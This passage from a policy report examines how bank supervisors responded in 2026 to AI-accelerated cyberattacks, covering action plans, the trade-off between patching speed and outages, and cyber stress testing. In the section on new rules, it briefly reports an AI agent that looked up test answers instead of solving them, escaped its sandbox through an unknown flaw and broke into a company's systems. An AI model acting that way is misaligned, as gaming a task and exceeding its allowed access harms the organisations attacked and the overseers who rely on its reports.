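Euro-area finance ministers discussed the banking sector with Buch on 9 November, nine days after the deadline. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for that meeting, says that the ECB was assessing the plans for areas to improve and intended to share good practices with the industry. Under the July letter, the ECB would also compare the plans across banks, which it calls a horizontal analysis, and send the conclusions to all of them.

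The overview describes the supervisor's role in this area as raising awareness, setting expectations and sharing information. It mentions tougher measures only in a passage about lending and other financial risks, where the ECB says it escalates when it has relevant findings. The ECB has the same powers over technology risk, but it presented the plans to ministers mainly as a way to help banks improve. Buch also appeared before the European Parliament's economic committee on 1 December, according to the ECB's *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026).

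Between these two meetings the ECB published the results of its annual review, in which supervisors score each bank's business, governance and risks and set its capital requirement. The results covered 108 banks and came out on 19 November with the supervisory priorities for 2027–29, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). The priorities concentrate on banks' financial and operational resilience. Operational resilience was already a priority for 2026–28, so frontier AI made an existing concern more urgent.

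The review found weaknesses in IT security and the management of digital risks at 92% of banks, or about 99 of the 108, according to finanza.com's *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026). This figure attracted attention, but it does not mean that attackers could break into 92% of banks, or that 92% of the action plans were inadequate. The ECB was still assessing the plans ten days before it published the review, so the figure mostly describes the banks' condition before they began to carry out the plans. A bank with one modest problem could also count the same as a bank with a dozen serious ones.

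A second figure better shows how serious the weaknesses are. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores. These are probably scores for technology or operational risk rather than overall scores. The ECB scores banks from 1 (best) to 4, and the average overall score in 2025 was 2.5. If three-quarters of banks had an overall score of 3 or worse, almost all the others would need a 1 to produce that average.

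Despite finding a weakness at nine banks in ten, the ECB did not raise capital requirements across the sector, according to its announcement of the review, *ECB keeps capital requirements broadly stable for 2027* (2026). Individual banks may still have received higher requirements, but the ECB is relying mainly on orders to make repairs and on the action plans. Most banks should be able to pay for the work, since the sector's return on equity had risen to almost 11%, according to il Giornale's *Bce, promosse le banche Ue. Le italiane in prima fila* (2026). They may find it harder to get skilled staff and enough time to change old systems safely.

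### What other authorities asked for

APRA wrote to Australian firms within about three weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, and the ECB's letter came exactly three months after the announcement. The table is based mainly on the survey by Crisanto and colleagues.

| Authority | Instrument in 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Letter to chief executives, 7 July | Action plan due by 31 October |
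| Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury (UK) | Joint statement, 15 May | Action on governance, software flaws, suppliers, access and recovery, with no public deadline |
| Federal Reserve (US) | Speech, 1 May, and testimony to Congress, 4 June | Regular contact with banks and a review of existing regulatory approaches |
| APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Letters, 30 April and 8 May, and a checklist for boards, August | Faster work on basic controls and clear responsibility at the top |
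| Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (Canada) | Two technology risk bulletins | Points to consider on resilience, and timely information for boards |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular, June | Review of defences against attacks at machine scale and speed |
| BaFin (Germany) | New division for short inspections | Quick checks on IT, and a call for faster patching |

The British authorities raised many of the same points as the ECB but did not publicly ask firms for plans by a set date. They had less need to, because binding rules already required British firms to be able to keep important services within their impact tolerances by March 2025. Supervisors can ask a firm whether a faster attack would breach those tolerances without new rules. Without a deadline, however, firms may still be left to decide how urgent the work is. The Financial Conduct Authority later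 reviewed a group of firms and concluded that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than the firms' ability to respond.

Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking. She still took a lighter approach because she wanted to leave banks free to adopt AI in ways that suit their business and management. This approach also fits her wider programme. In late 2025 the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. Supervisory guidance also does not have the force of law under a rule that US bank regulators adopted in 2021.

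Bowman's approach spares banks some paperwork. The largest banks hardly needed a letter to learn about Mythos, since their chief executives had heard about it at the Treasury and JPMorgan Chase was among the first to get access. But the approach is less helpful to a small bank that does not know where to start, and it gives examiners no common document for measuring progress. State authorities can fill part of this gap, as New York's Department of Financial Services did when it issued guidance on the extra measures firms should consider when the cyber threat is unusually high.

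Australia and Canada place more emphasis on boards. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Canadian supervisor expects directors to receive timely information about how faster threats could affect prevention, detection and recovery. In Australia, APRA and ASIC met with the industry before publishing their checklist for boards and executives. ASIC also wanted each firm's measures to suit its size and complexity. Directors can approve spending and postpone other projects, which a security team cannot do alone. But a checklist may also let a board record that it discussed a problem without resolving it.

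Hong Kong's circular stands out because it told banks to assume that attacks will arrive at machine scale and speed. Banks then have to consider whether their staff could react in time, whereas if they were asked only whether their defences are adequate, they would be likely to say yes. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority was also developing a new framework for testing recovery, because it thought successful breaches might become more likely.

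BaFin's president chose shorter, more frequent inspections. These "IT spotlight" inspections take far less time than a full review, so BaFin can use them to respond to a recent incident or a new threat. A short visit can check a single claim, such as a bank's claim to know which of its servers are open to the internet, but it cannot assess the bank's whole technology strategy. Inspections like these would complement the ECB's plans.

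None of these authorities has published evidence that its method makes banks safer than the other methods do. The ECB has created the clearest record of what banks have promised, while BaFin's inspections are the most direct way to check whether a bank has kept a particular promise.

### Existing rules or new ones

Crisanto and colleagues found that these authorities used different instruments but mostly asked for the same thing, which was faster work under existing rules to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The authorities also draw on one another's guidance. Buch's letter has a reading list of 13 documents, 11 of them from outside the EU's institutions, including guidance from Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

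The survey is good evidence that the supervisors it covers agree with one another, but it does not show whether they are right. Its table covers 11 jurisdictions, counting the EU separately from Germany and Spain, and does not include China, India or Brazil. It lists only authorities that had responded, so it cannot show how many had done nothing. Officials from the authorities covered commented on the paper, which probably made it more accurate, but it is not an independent test of their policies.

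The best argument for using existing rules is that the same defences work against human and AI attackers. Crisanto and colleagues describe a case from the winter before Mythos, when one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal more than 150 gigabytes of data. AI did much of the technical work, but Gambit Security, the company that investigated the attack, concluded that standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved. The case is weaker evidence that such measures would work against newer models, such as those that took over the Zero Energy network.

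Supervisors can also use existing rules immediately. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022 and gave firms about two years to prepare. If legislators had started writing a law about Mythos in April 2026 and allowed a similar period, newer models would have overtaken Mythos long before the law applied. A rule that requires banks to fix serious flaws promptly does not go out of date in this way, although supervisors have to keep revising what counts as prompt.

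However, telling banks again to follow DORA may not achieve much, because it had already applied for almost two years when the ECB's own review reported weaknesses at 92% of banks. That figure is a better argument for stricter enforcement, with deadlines that the ECB is willing to back with orders and fines, than for different rules, because a bank that fails to meet a general requirement would probably also fail to meet one specific to AI.

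The case for new rules is stronger for AI that banks run themselves. The ECB reports that more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI and 85% use generative AI. Some of these systems are agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent given a set of test problems searched for the answers instead of solving them. It used an unknown flaw to get onto the internet and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test, so a bank's agent is unlikely to do the same. But older rules on access and software changes give little guidance on an authorised program that decides how to complete a task.

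Crisanto and colleagues accept this point and recommend that banks using such systems also keep a list of their agents and a log of what each one does, restrict the tools and data each agent can use, require human approval for high-impact actions, and have a reliable way to stop each agent. These are in effect AI-specific rules, but they fit within an existing framework for technology risk, so the disagreement over whether to write new rules is smaller than it first appears.

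The FSB has also produced sound practices for AI adoption, which it put out for consultation in June 2026 and published in final form in October. They cover how financial firms adopt AI, whereas Buch's letter is mainly about attackers who use it. They are weaker than the standards that FSB members promise to adopt, because they offer examples of good practice rather than requirements. A national supervisor can use them to decide what to ask a bank about its AI agents, but must rely on its own country's law if the bank has no answer.

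The international guidance on cyberattacks is older and applies whether or not the attacker uses AI. The FSB expects boards to set clear, achievable objectives for recovering from an incident and to check whether the firm meets them. The global association of insurance supervisors expects insurers to set impact tolerances and keep an up-to-date list of their critical services and outside suppliers.

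### Telling a real plan from a paper one

A bank can meet the ECB's formal requirements with a plan that changes very little. For example, a plan could say "The bank will strengthen its management of vulnerabilities during 2027". This includes a measure and a date, but nobody could show that the bank had failed to do it. A better commitment would be that by 31 January a named manager will list every server reachable from the internet, and by 31 March will disconnect the unnecessary ones. On 1 February a supervisor could ask for the list and compare it with a scan from outside the bank. Any server in the scan but not on the list would show that the work is incomplete.

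Supervisors can also check whether the plan is possible with the staff available. If a bank can test and install 200 fixes a month and its suppliers start issuing 400, the backlog will grow by 200 a month and reach 1,200 after half a year unless the bank adds capacity. A plan that promises faster patching without extra staff, automation or a rule for deciding which fixes can wait is not credible. Buch asked management to assess this capacity, so a supervisor can reasonably ask to see the calculation.

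Spending and past behaviour are harder to misrepresent than intentions. A bank that takes the plan seriously will probably have approved money for it, begun hiring, changed supplier contracts or postponed another project. Board minutes and budgets from after 7 July should show this. The supervisor can also check the bank's record on older findings. If the bank has already missed two deadlines for replacing the same outdated system, a third date in a new document is weak evidence that it will replace the system. The supervisor could require a binding decision or an interim protection instead of accepting the new date.

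A supervisor that compares all the plans can find problems that can't be seen in any single one. Several banks may have submitted nearly the same text from a consultant, or one bank may expect to finish in three months a job for which its peers allow a year. Dozens of banks may also intend to buy protection from the same security company. Each purchase could be sensible on its own, but together they increase concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail at once because they share a supplier.

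The comparison can also mislead, because a bank that is better than average may still have serious weaknesses if most banks do. Once the ECB circulates examples of good practice, banks will also learn what wording it likes, and next year's plans may improve more than the banks' systems do. The collected plans also need careful protection, because they describe unfinished repairs at the euro area's largest banks, and that information would be valuable to a foreign state like the one in the ESRB's espionage scenario.

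In the end a supervisor has to look at the systems, through short inspections or through the stress tests and controlled attacks that authorities already use. It can choose a few commitments from each plan and check them against the bank's records, without telling the bank in advance which ones. Even ten checks would be useful. If a bank had completed only 70% of the actions it reported as finished, there would be a less than 3% chance that ten chosen at random were all complete.

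Supervisors can also ask banks how their plans have changed since October. The banks finished them before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and before AISI published the Zero Energy results. A bank that is working from its plan should be able to name a date it has brought forward or a system it has given higher priority.

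## Speeding up software patching without causing outages

Most of the authorities that responded to frontier AI want banks to install patches faster, and the ECB asked for this in its July letter. But a patch changes a working system, and a bad patch can stop payments as completely as an attack can. Supervisors who demand faster patching therefore have to decide how many outages they would accept to get fewer break-ins.

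### How a patch reaches a bank's servers

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the operating system of a bank's payment servers. The researcher customarily reports it privately to the software's maker and waits before publishing the details, so that the maker can write a patch. According to the ESRB, this wait is often as long as 90 days for more severe flaws, although it is not mandatory.

A bank usually starts work when the software's maker releases a patch. Its staff find out which machines run the affected software. They rank the flaw against the other unpatched flaws by severity, how likely attackers are to use it and which services it would affect. Engineers install the patch on a test copy of the system and check that payments still go through. Managers then approve the change and choose a time, often a night or a weekend. Staff then install the patch, ideally on a few servers first,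 and keep the old version ready in case something breaks.

All this can take weeks, which was tolerable while attackers were slow too. They had to work out how to abuse the flaw and then adapt the exploit to a particular target. AI speeds up both tasks, and the patch itself helps attackers because the changed code shows where the flaw was. The ESRB says frontier models can reportedly complete the whole process in well under a day. After the first attack, widespread automated attacks may follow within hours instead of weeks.

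The models cannot exploit every flaw. In a test called ExploitGym, a model receives evidence of a real vulnerability and has to build an exploit for it. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases, or 17%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120 and the earlier GPT-5.4 in 54. Newer models probably do better, but in the spring most known flaws were still hard for models to exploit. A bank cannot easily predict which flaws will remain hard to exploit.

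AI can find flaws and help banks sort them, but it helps less with the slowest steps in patching. A bank still has to wait for its supplier to write the patch. Engineers then have to test the patch with every system that connects to the payment servers, and somebody has to take responsibility for the change. The ESRB expects periods when attackers can build an exploit from a patch faster than a bank can test and install it.

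### Evidence that repairs are falling behind

Organisations were already falling behind on patching before Mythos. Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the telecoms company Verizon in which unpatched software was, for the first time, the most common way into an organisation. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting vulnerabilities and 13% by abusing passwords and other credentials. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency CISA defines as critical, down from 38% the year before.

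These figures cover many industries, and banks may do better than average. They also do not show how many attackers used AI. Still, they suggest that many organisations could not keep up with flaws even before AI began to find more. In the spring Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found had no patch yet. The technology chief of Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a surge in updates, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. Microsoft's monthly release in August fixed roughly 400 flaws.

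The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) review of firms, published on 2 September, helps to explain why repairs lag behind discovery. Firms told the FCA that even after experts had rejected a substantial proportion of a model's findings, the genuine ones put considerable pressure on repair teams. The FCA lists several likely bottlenecks, including confirming that a finding is real, testing patches, approving emergency changes and proving that the flaw has gone. The review contains no repair times or counts of flaws, so it does not show how severe these bottlenecks are, and it sets no new rules.

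Firms also reported a problem with ranking software flaws by severity. A frontier model can combine several low-rated flaws into one serious route into a system, and a bank that repairs only the highest-rated flaws may leave that route open. Several firms therefore now give more weight to the disruption an attack could cause than to the rating of each flaw.

In June 2026 Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together banks, insurers, market infrastructures and authorities, published voluntary guidance on frontier AI. Repair times may need to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience*. CMORG also tells firms to balance rapid patching against its effects on services. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, also recommends deadlines of hours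 or days in its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory*. CISA gives US federal agencies three days to fix some flaws. A deadline of hours may be realistic for a web server that staff can quickly rebuild, but it is much harder to meet for a payment system connected to dozens of others.

### The race to patch PHP

PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how a flaw ranked as minor can become an emergency. In 2024 an outside audit of PHP's core reported two flaws in one part of the code and classed one of them as causing only a crash. Within six weeks in 2026, three teams working separately each built an attack from that flaw, according to Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. Tolmo sells security tools, but the engineer who wrote the article had worked on the audit. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) confirms that the flaws found in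 2024 went unfixed because they did not seem exploitable.

In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could take control of servers running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how a small group kept the attack secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix that involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. On 20 October, reference numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. The next morning, another company released software containing the fix before PHP's maintainers had published it.

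The maintainers released their patches later that day, 21 October. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Even a site that installed the patch within a minute of its release would have been open to attack for four days.

Many operators needed much longer than a minute. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. An up-to-date list of its software would have saved a bank much of this time. Temporary changes to settings could reduce the risk, but a PHP developer quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) said patching was the only real protection. The British government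 took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed patches, according to Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026).

It is hard to say how much damage the rush prevented. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had largely been averted. Five days later, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new chain of exploits was hitting servers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. A small number of break-ins would not answer that question, because it could mean that patching worked or that the danger was smaller than feared.

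The maintainers did not treat every flaw as an emergency. Researchers soon revealed another serious one, which did not get an emergency patch, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*. Banks will have to make similar choices, but PHP mostly runs websites, and a bank that rushes a fix to a payment system has more to lose.

### The cost of a bad update

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how expensive a faulty update can be. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than $5 billion, and says that people regard it as the largest operational incident in history.

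The comparison is imperfect because the update was a routine file that helped CrowdStrike's software recognise new attacks, not a patch for a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sent the file to customers' machines automatically, without it going through a bank's own tests, so even a bank with excellent change control would still have had its machines crash. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a small share of machines first and checking for problems.

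Staged installation is useful for ordinary patches too. If every bank installs the same patch on the same day, a mistake in it could stop them all at once. CMORG advises firms to plan for large-scale, coordinated patching and to have contingency plans for connected systems. Banks could also coordinate by staggering installation over a few hours, although the later banks would be exposed to attackers for longer.

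### Rules that can slow a repair

DORA requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their technology. Other countries have similar rules, because untested changes often cause outages. The ESRB accepts that these processes are necessary but says they may also slow defence. A bank could therefore break one requirement by leaving a serious flaw unpatched, and another by patching it without adequate tests.

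International bodies have warned against rushing patches as well as delaying them. After its meeting on 1 June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said that patching matters but "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". Bailey repeated the point to the G20 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. In a Bank of England letter to the British MP Meg Hillier, he wrote that faster patching may be permanent. Firms should therefore plan for the risks it creates if their testing and recovery cannot keep up.

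DORA's detailed standards provide for emergency patches and let a bank document and approve an emergency change after making it, so the legal conflict is smaller than it first appears. DORA usually doesn't require a bank to wait two weeks for a committee to meet. Managers may still prefer to wait, because an inspector can easily show that a test record is missing, but nobody can prove that a quick patch prevented a break-in.

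British authorities have left this problem largely to firms. In a joint statement in May, they told firms to assess and fix flaws faster, more often and at scale, including through automation, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026). The version published by the FCA says the statement introduces no new expectations. The trade body UK Finance reports that a coming Bank of England consultation on technology rules will consider frontier AI. The Bank could use the consultation to explain how much testing is enough in an emergency.

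### When waiting becomes more expensive

The right speed depends on how likely attackers are to strike while the bank is testing. In an example with invented numbers, a bank can either test a patch for 14 days and then install it with a 0.5% chance of an outage, or install it within one day with a 3% chance of an outage. A breach would cost 100 and an outage 10.

The expected loss from each option is the chance of an outage times 10, plus the number of days of exposure times the daily chance of a breach times 100.

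| Daily chance of a breach | Expected cost of waiting 14 days | Expected cost of patching in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19 | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 |
| 0.02% | 0.05 + 0.28 = 0.33 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.05 + 14 = about 14 | 0.30 + 1 = 1.3 |

Patching in one day adds 0.25 to the expected cost of outages but avoids 13 days of exposure. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost only if the daily chance of a breach is below 0.25 ÷ (13 × 100), or about 0.02%. At a daily chance of 1%, adding up the daily chances slightly overstates the cost of waiting, which is closer to 13, but this does not affect the conclusion.

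The threshold varies widely between systems. If an outage cost as much as a breach, as it might in a payment system that many banks share, waiting would remain cheaper until the daily risk reached about 0.2%. A single deadline would therefore be too late for some systems and too early for others.

A bank also can't rush every patch. If it rushed 20 such patches in a month, it would have about a 46% chance of at least one outage, compared with about 10% if it tested each patch for the full 14 days. It therefore has to rank patches to decide which to rush, even though AI has made the old rankings less reliable.

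Nobody knows the daily risk, and it can change suddenly. It may be close to zero while a flaw is secret and then jump within hours when the details leak, as they did with PHP. A bank that estimates the risk from past years will probably wait too long to patch. The bank may also count only its own losses, but a supervisor has to consider the other banks that would be waiting for that bank's payments.

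### Remedies and what supervisors would have to accept

One remedy is for supervisors to tolerate more planned downtime. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms and wants such downtime treated as evidence of responsible security practice, not operational failure. Its members would benefit from this leniency, but the argument is reasonable. Supervisors would have to accept that customers sometimes cannot make payments for an hour on a weekday, and count planned outages separately from unplanned ones. They could still set a limit. For example, a two-hour outage fits easily within an impact tolerance of one day, but an outage every afternoon would suggest a deeper problem.

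CMORG also recommends agreeing emergency repair procedures in advance, according to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). A bank would decide beforehand who can approve a patch overnight, which tests staff must never skip and how they would reverse the change. Supervisors would then see less detailed records and some outages caused by sensible decisions. If they punished a bank that had followed its agreed procedure, managers at other banks would probably go back to delaying patches. But supervisors would also have to stop banks from calling every change an emergency to avoid ordinary checks.

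Some old systems cannot be patched in time, or at all. CMORG suggests isolating or removing them, and using other protections where a bank cannot patch immediately. FS-ISAC's April *Sector Risk Advisory* is more cautious. It tells firms to end long-standing exceptions where a patch exists and not to assume that other protections are enough.

The invented example can show when such a protection is good enough. At a daily breach risk of 0.1%, waiting 14 days costs 1.45 and patching immediately costs 0.40. A barrier that stopped 90% of attacks would cut the cost of waiting to 0.19, making waiting the better choice, but one that stopped only half would cut it to 0.75, which is still worse than patching immediately. Supervisors could let a bank leave a known flaw behind a barrier if the bank had tested the barrier and set a date for removing the flaw.

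AI-assisted testing may be the most valuable remedy because it could make fast patching safer. A model could write extra tests and compare how a system behaves before and after a patch. If this cut the outage risk of one-day patching from 3% to 1%, waiting would be cheaper only when the daily breach risk was below about 0.004%. However, the FCA's review does not measure whether AI makes patches safer, and the firms it covered still relied on specialists to check what models found.

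Supervisors would have to accept that no person had read every test and that an AI tool had access to important systems. Because of that access, CMORG tells firms to govern AI as something with privileged access. If many banks used the same model to test the same patch, the model might miss the same mistake at all of them. A bank could reduce this risk by keeping a few simple tests that do not depend on the model, such as sending a small payment and checking that it arrives.

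### Signs of too much haste or delay

Supervisors can infer that banks are probably patching faster than they can test if more outages begin soon after a patch, staff reverse more patches, or banks make a growing share of changes through the emergency route. Signs that banks are patching too slowly include a growing backlog of serious flaws, exceptions that managers keep renewing, and break-ins through flaws that already had a patch.

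Supervisors should look at outages and the patching backlog together, because a bank with very few outages may be well run or may be leaving its systems unpatched. FS-ISAC recommends judging the people responsible for a system on both how quickly they patch it and how well it performs, which would make it harder for them to improve one result by neglecting the other. If outages and the backlog both grow, the bank probably lacks staff or testing capacity, and lengthening or shortening its patching deadline will not solve that.

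Average repair times can hide the most dangerous delays. If a bank fixed 95% of its serious flaws within two days and left the other 5% open for a year, its average repair time would be about 20 days and its median at most two. A supervisor could not tell from either figure which systems had been open to attack all year. The supervisor should therefore ask for a list of the oldest unpatched flaws, with the service each one threatens and the reason it has not been fixed.

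## Testing whether banks can withstand and recover from an attack

Some attacks will get through however fast banks patch their systems. McCaul (2024), in *Cyber risk*, a presentation for the ECB, accepted that no IT environment is fully secure. A bank's written recovery plan is weak evidence that it could recover, because nobody knows whether a backup works until somebody restores it. Supervisors therefore use three kinds of exercise to check. The table describes the usual form of each.

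| | Cyber stress test | Threat-led penetration test | Sector-wide crisis exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Firms show how they would recover from an attack that has already succeeded | Hired specialists attack a firm's live systems | Many firms and authorities rehearse one emergency together |
| Who sets the scenario | The supervisor or central bank | Specialists who study the firm's likely attackers, with the authority's approval | Authorities and industry together |
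| What it measures | Ability to keep services going and restore them | Whether attackers get in, and whether staff notice | Communication and joint decisions |
| How often | No common cycle; 2022, 2024 and 2026 in Britain | Normally at least every three years under DORA | About every two years in Britain |
| After a poor result | Feedback and supervisory follow-up | A repair plan that the authority reviews | Shared lessons, usually with no penalty for any one firm |

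### The ECB's 2024 stress test

An authority can add a cyberattack to an ordinary financial stress test and calculate how much money a bank would lose. Alternatively, it can examine whether the bank could keep operating, which is what supervisors usually mean by a cyber stress test. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) explains that this second approach produces no single number comparable to a financial stress test's capital ratio. Authorities therefore rarely give banks a pass or fail, and often treat the tests as a way to learn.

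The ECB ran its first cyber stress test between January and July 2024. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases behind each bank's core systems. The banks had to show they could activate their crisis plans, work out which services the attack would affect, inform customers and law enforcement, operate temporarily by other means, and restore their data from backups.

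The ECB (2024) tested 109 banks. All of them filled in a questionnaire and submitted documents, but only 28 also had to actually restore their systems, prove that the restoration had worked and receive supervisors on site. For the other 81 banks, about three-quarters of the total, the ECB relied on the questionnaire and documents.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks in place but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, understand their dependence on technology suppliers and estimate losses properly. It published only an anonymous summary, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 28 banks restored their systems in time. Some weaknesses lasted, since Buch was still telling banks in a July 2026 letter to fix problems from this test.

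Each bank received individual feedback, and its results went into the ECB's annual review. The results had no direct effect on Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital that supervisors recommend after a financial stress test. Supervisors could still decide, through the annual review, to raise a bank's capital requirement because of a serious weakness.

Some evidence suggests that the test changed banks' behaviour anyway. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used confidential ECB data to estimate how much each bank would normally spend on cyber security, given its characteristics. It classed the half that spent least relative to this estimate as laggards. After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, average spending rose by about 45%, and spending by laggards rose by 81% relative to the other banks.

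The 45% figure is hard to interpret because the EU had adopted DORA three months before the announcement, and banks would have spent more to prepare for it anyway. The comparison between laggards and other banks is more convincing, since DORA applied to both groups, although laggards may have needed to do more to comply. Three of the six authors work at the ECB. The study measures spending, and a bank can spend more without recovering any faster.

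The most useful result for supervisors is that the increase came from laggards that received a lot of attention during the test, such as detailed findings and queries about their data. Laggards that received little attention showed no statistically significant change. If this is right, a supervisor who sends 109 banks a questionnaire but questions only a few closely should expect most of the benefit at those few.

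### The Bank of England's tests

The Bank of England uses its tests to study the financial system more than to judge individual banks, and participation is voluntary. Baudino considers a cooperative approach natural for such tests, because no rules define how resilient a whole system should be and firms may know better than the authorities how to work around a technical failure. However, a supervisor learns little about firms that do not take part.

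The 2022 test concerned a retail payment system whose data had become unreliable. One lesson was that banks should prepare to soften the effects of a failure as well as look for another way to make the payment. For example, a bank could give credit to a customer whose wages are delayed. The 2024 test involved wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. That test used three versions of the scenario, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack.

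Participants in 2024 modelled the scenario well but did not fully understand the impact tolerance for the system as a whole. British firms set impact tolerances for their own important services. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the entire British financial system, has a separate tolerance for payments and settlement, which should generally be completed by the end of the day they are due.

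A firm can stay within its own tolerance and still cause the system to exceed the committee's. For example, a bank that suspects an intruder has entered a shared payment system may disconnect to protect itself. Its own customers may be able to wait until the next day, but other banks were counting on its payments that day. One of the main 2024 findings in the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* is that firms need to understand what disconnection involves, so that they can keep some connections open where the risk allows. Wholesale payment services are often difficult to replace because they can be too complex and specialised to move elsewhere, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025).

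Denmark's supervisor combined the two approaches. GRIP's *Danish FSA first to perform cyber stress testing for financial companies* reports that it tested Danske Bank, Jyske Bank, Nykredit and Sydbank along with three data centres. The supervisor gave each firm its own report but imposed no sanctions. It then ran a second test with the Danish central bank to see how the sector would handle a similar failure together.

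### Attacks on live systems

A threat-led penetration test shows whether attackers could break into a bank and how far they would get before anyone noticed. A cyber stress test starts from the assumption that they have already broken in.

Only a few people at the bank know about the test in advance. A specialist company first studies which criminals or states would be likely to attack this bank and what they would want. Testers turn this into an attack plan, which the authority's test managers approve. The testers then attack the bank's real systems, usually for at least 12 weeks, while the bank's security staff believe that any intrusion they see is genuine. Afterwards, the testers and security staff go through what happened step by step, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.

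The ECB and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common method for such tests, in 2018. Countries could choose whether to adopt it. DORA made the tests compulsory for firms that authorities select, mainly for their importance and technology risk. These firms must be tested at least every three years unless an authority sets a different interval. The largest banks must use outside testers. After the test, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, but this does not certify that the bank is secure. *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* lists these tests among the ECB's new duties under DORA.

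Britain has its own version, CBEST, and its regulators publish the common findings every year. The 2025 findings, published on 20 January 2026, described gaps in firms' defences, some of them foundational, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026). They added no new requirements. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts CBEST with the American approach, which relies more on tabletop exercises, where managers talk through a scenario but nobody attacks a system.

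Testers were still finding basic weaknesses at important British firms, which is discouraging, but this does not show that firms have failed to improve, because the regulators test different firms in different years and good testers nearly always find something. A supervisor would learn more from comparing two tests of the same bank. If the testers went unnoticed for 40 days in the first test and four days in the second, the bank's defences have probably improved, even if the testers got in both times.

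These tests could also help show how a frontier model would do against a defended bank. AISI's results leave this open because its simulated networks had no active defenders. A penetration test takes place at a real bank with real security staff, so supervisors would get much better evidence if testers used a frontier model to attack. This would also make the test riskier, because a model working at high speed on live payment systems could cause an outage. Testers would have to restrict what the model could change and be able to stop it at once.

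### Rehearsing a crisis together

A sector-wide exercise tests whether people at different institutions can make decisions together when they have little time and poor information. Britain's is called SIMEX and takes place about every two years. In April 2024 the G7's financial authorities rehearsed their response to a large cross-border attack. Baudino notes that Australia's central bank has held an exercise on its high-value payment system.

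Participants in an exercise might learn, for example, that two authorities plan to tell the public different things, or that nobody knows who can decide to keep a payment system open late. Such problems are easy to fix before an attack. But exercises are scheduled and senior staff are available for them, while a real attack may begin on a Saturday night and disable the email system that everyone planned to use.

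### New scenarios since 2025

In July 2025, the Bank of England renamed its cyber stress tests Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests and extended them beyond payments and settlement. It will invite every systemically important firm in rotation, and organisations it does not regulate can join as observers and advisers. The 2026 test began in April and examines the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank aligned it with that year's SIMEX, which should make it possible to compare the decisions firms make under pressure with the responses they write over months. The Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027.

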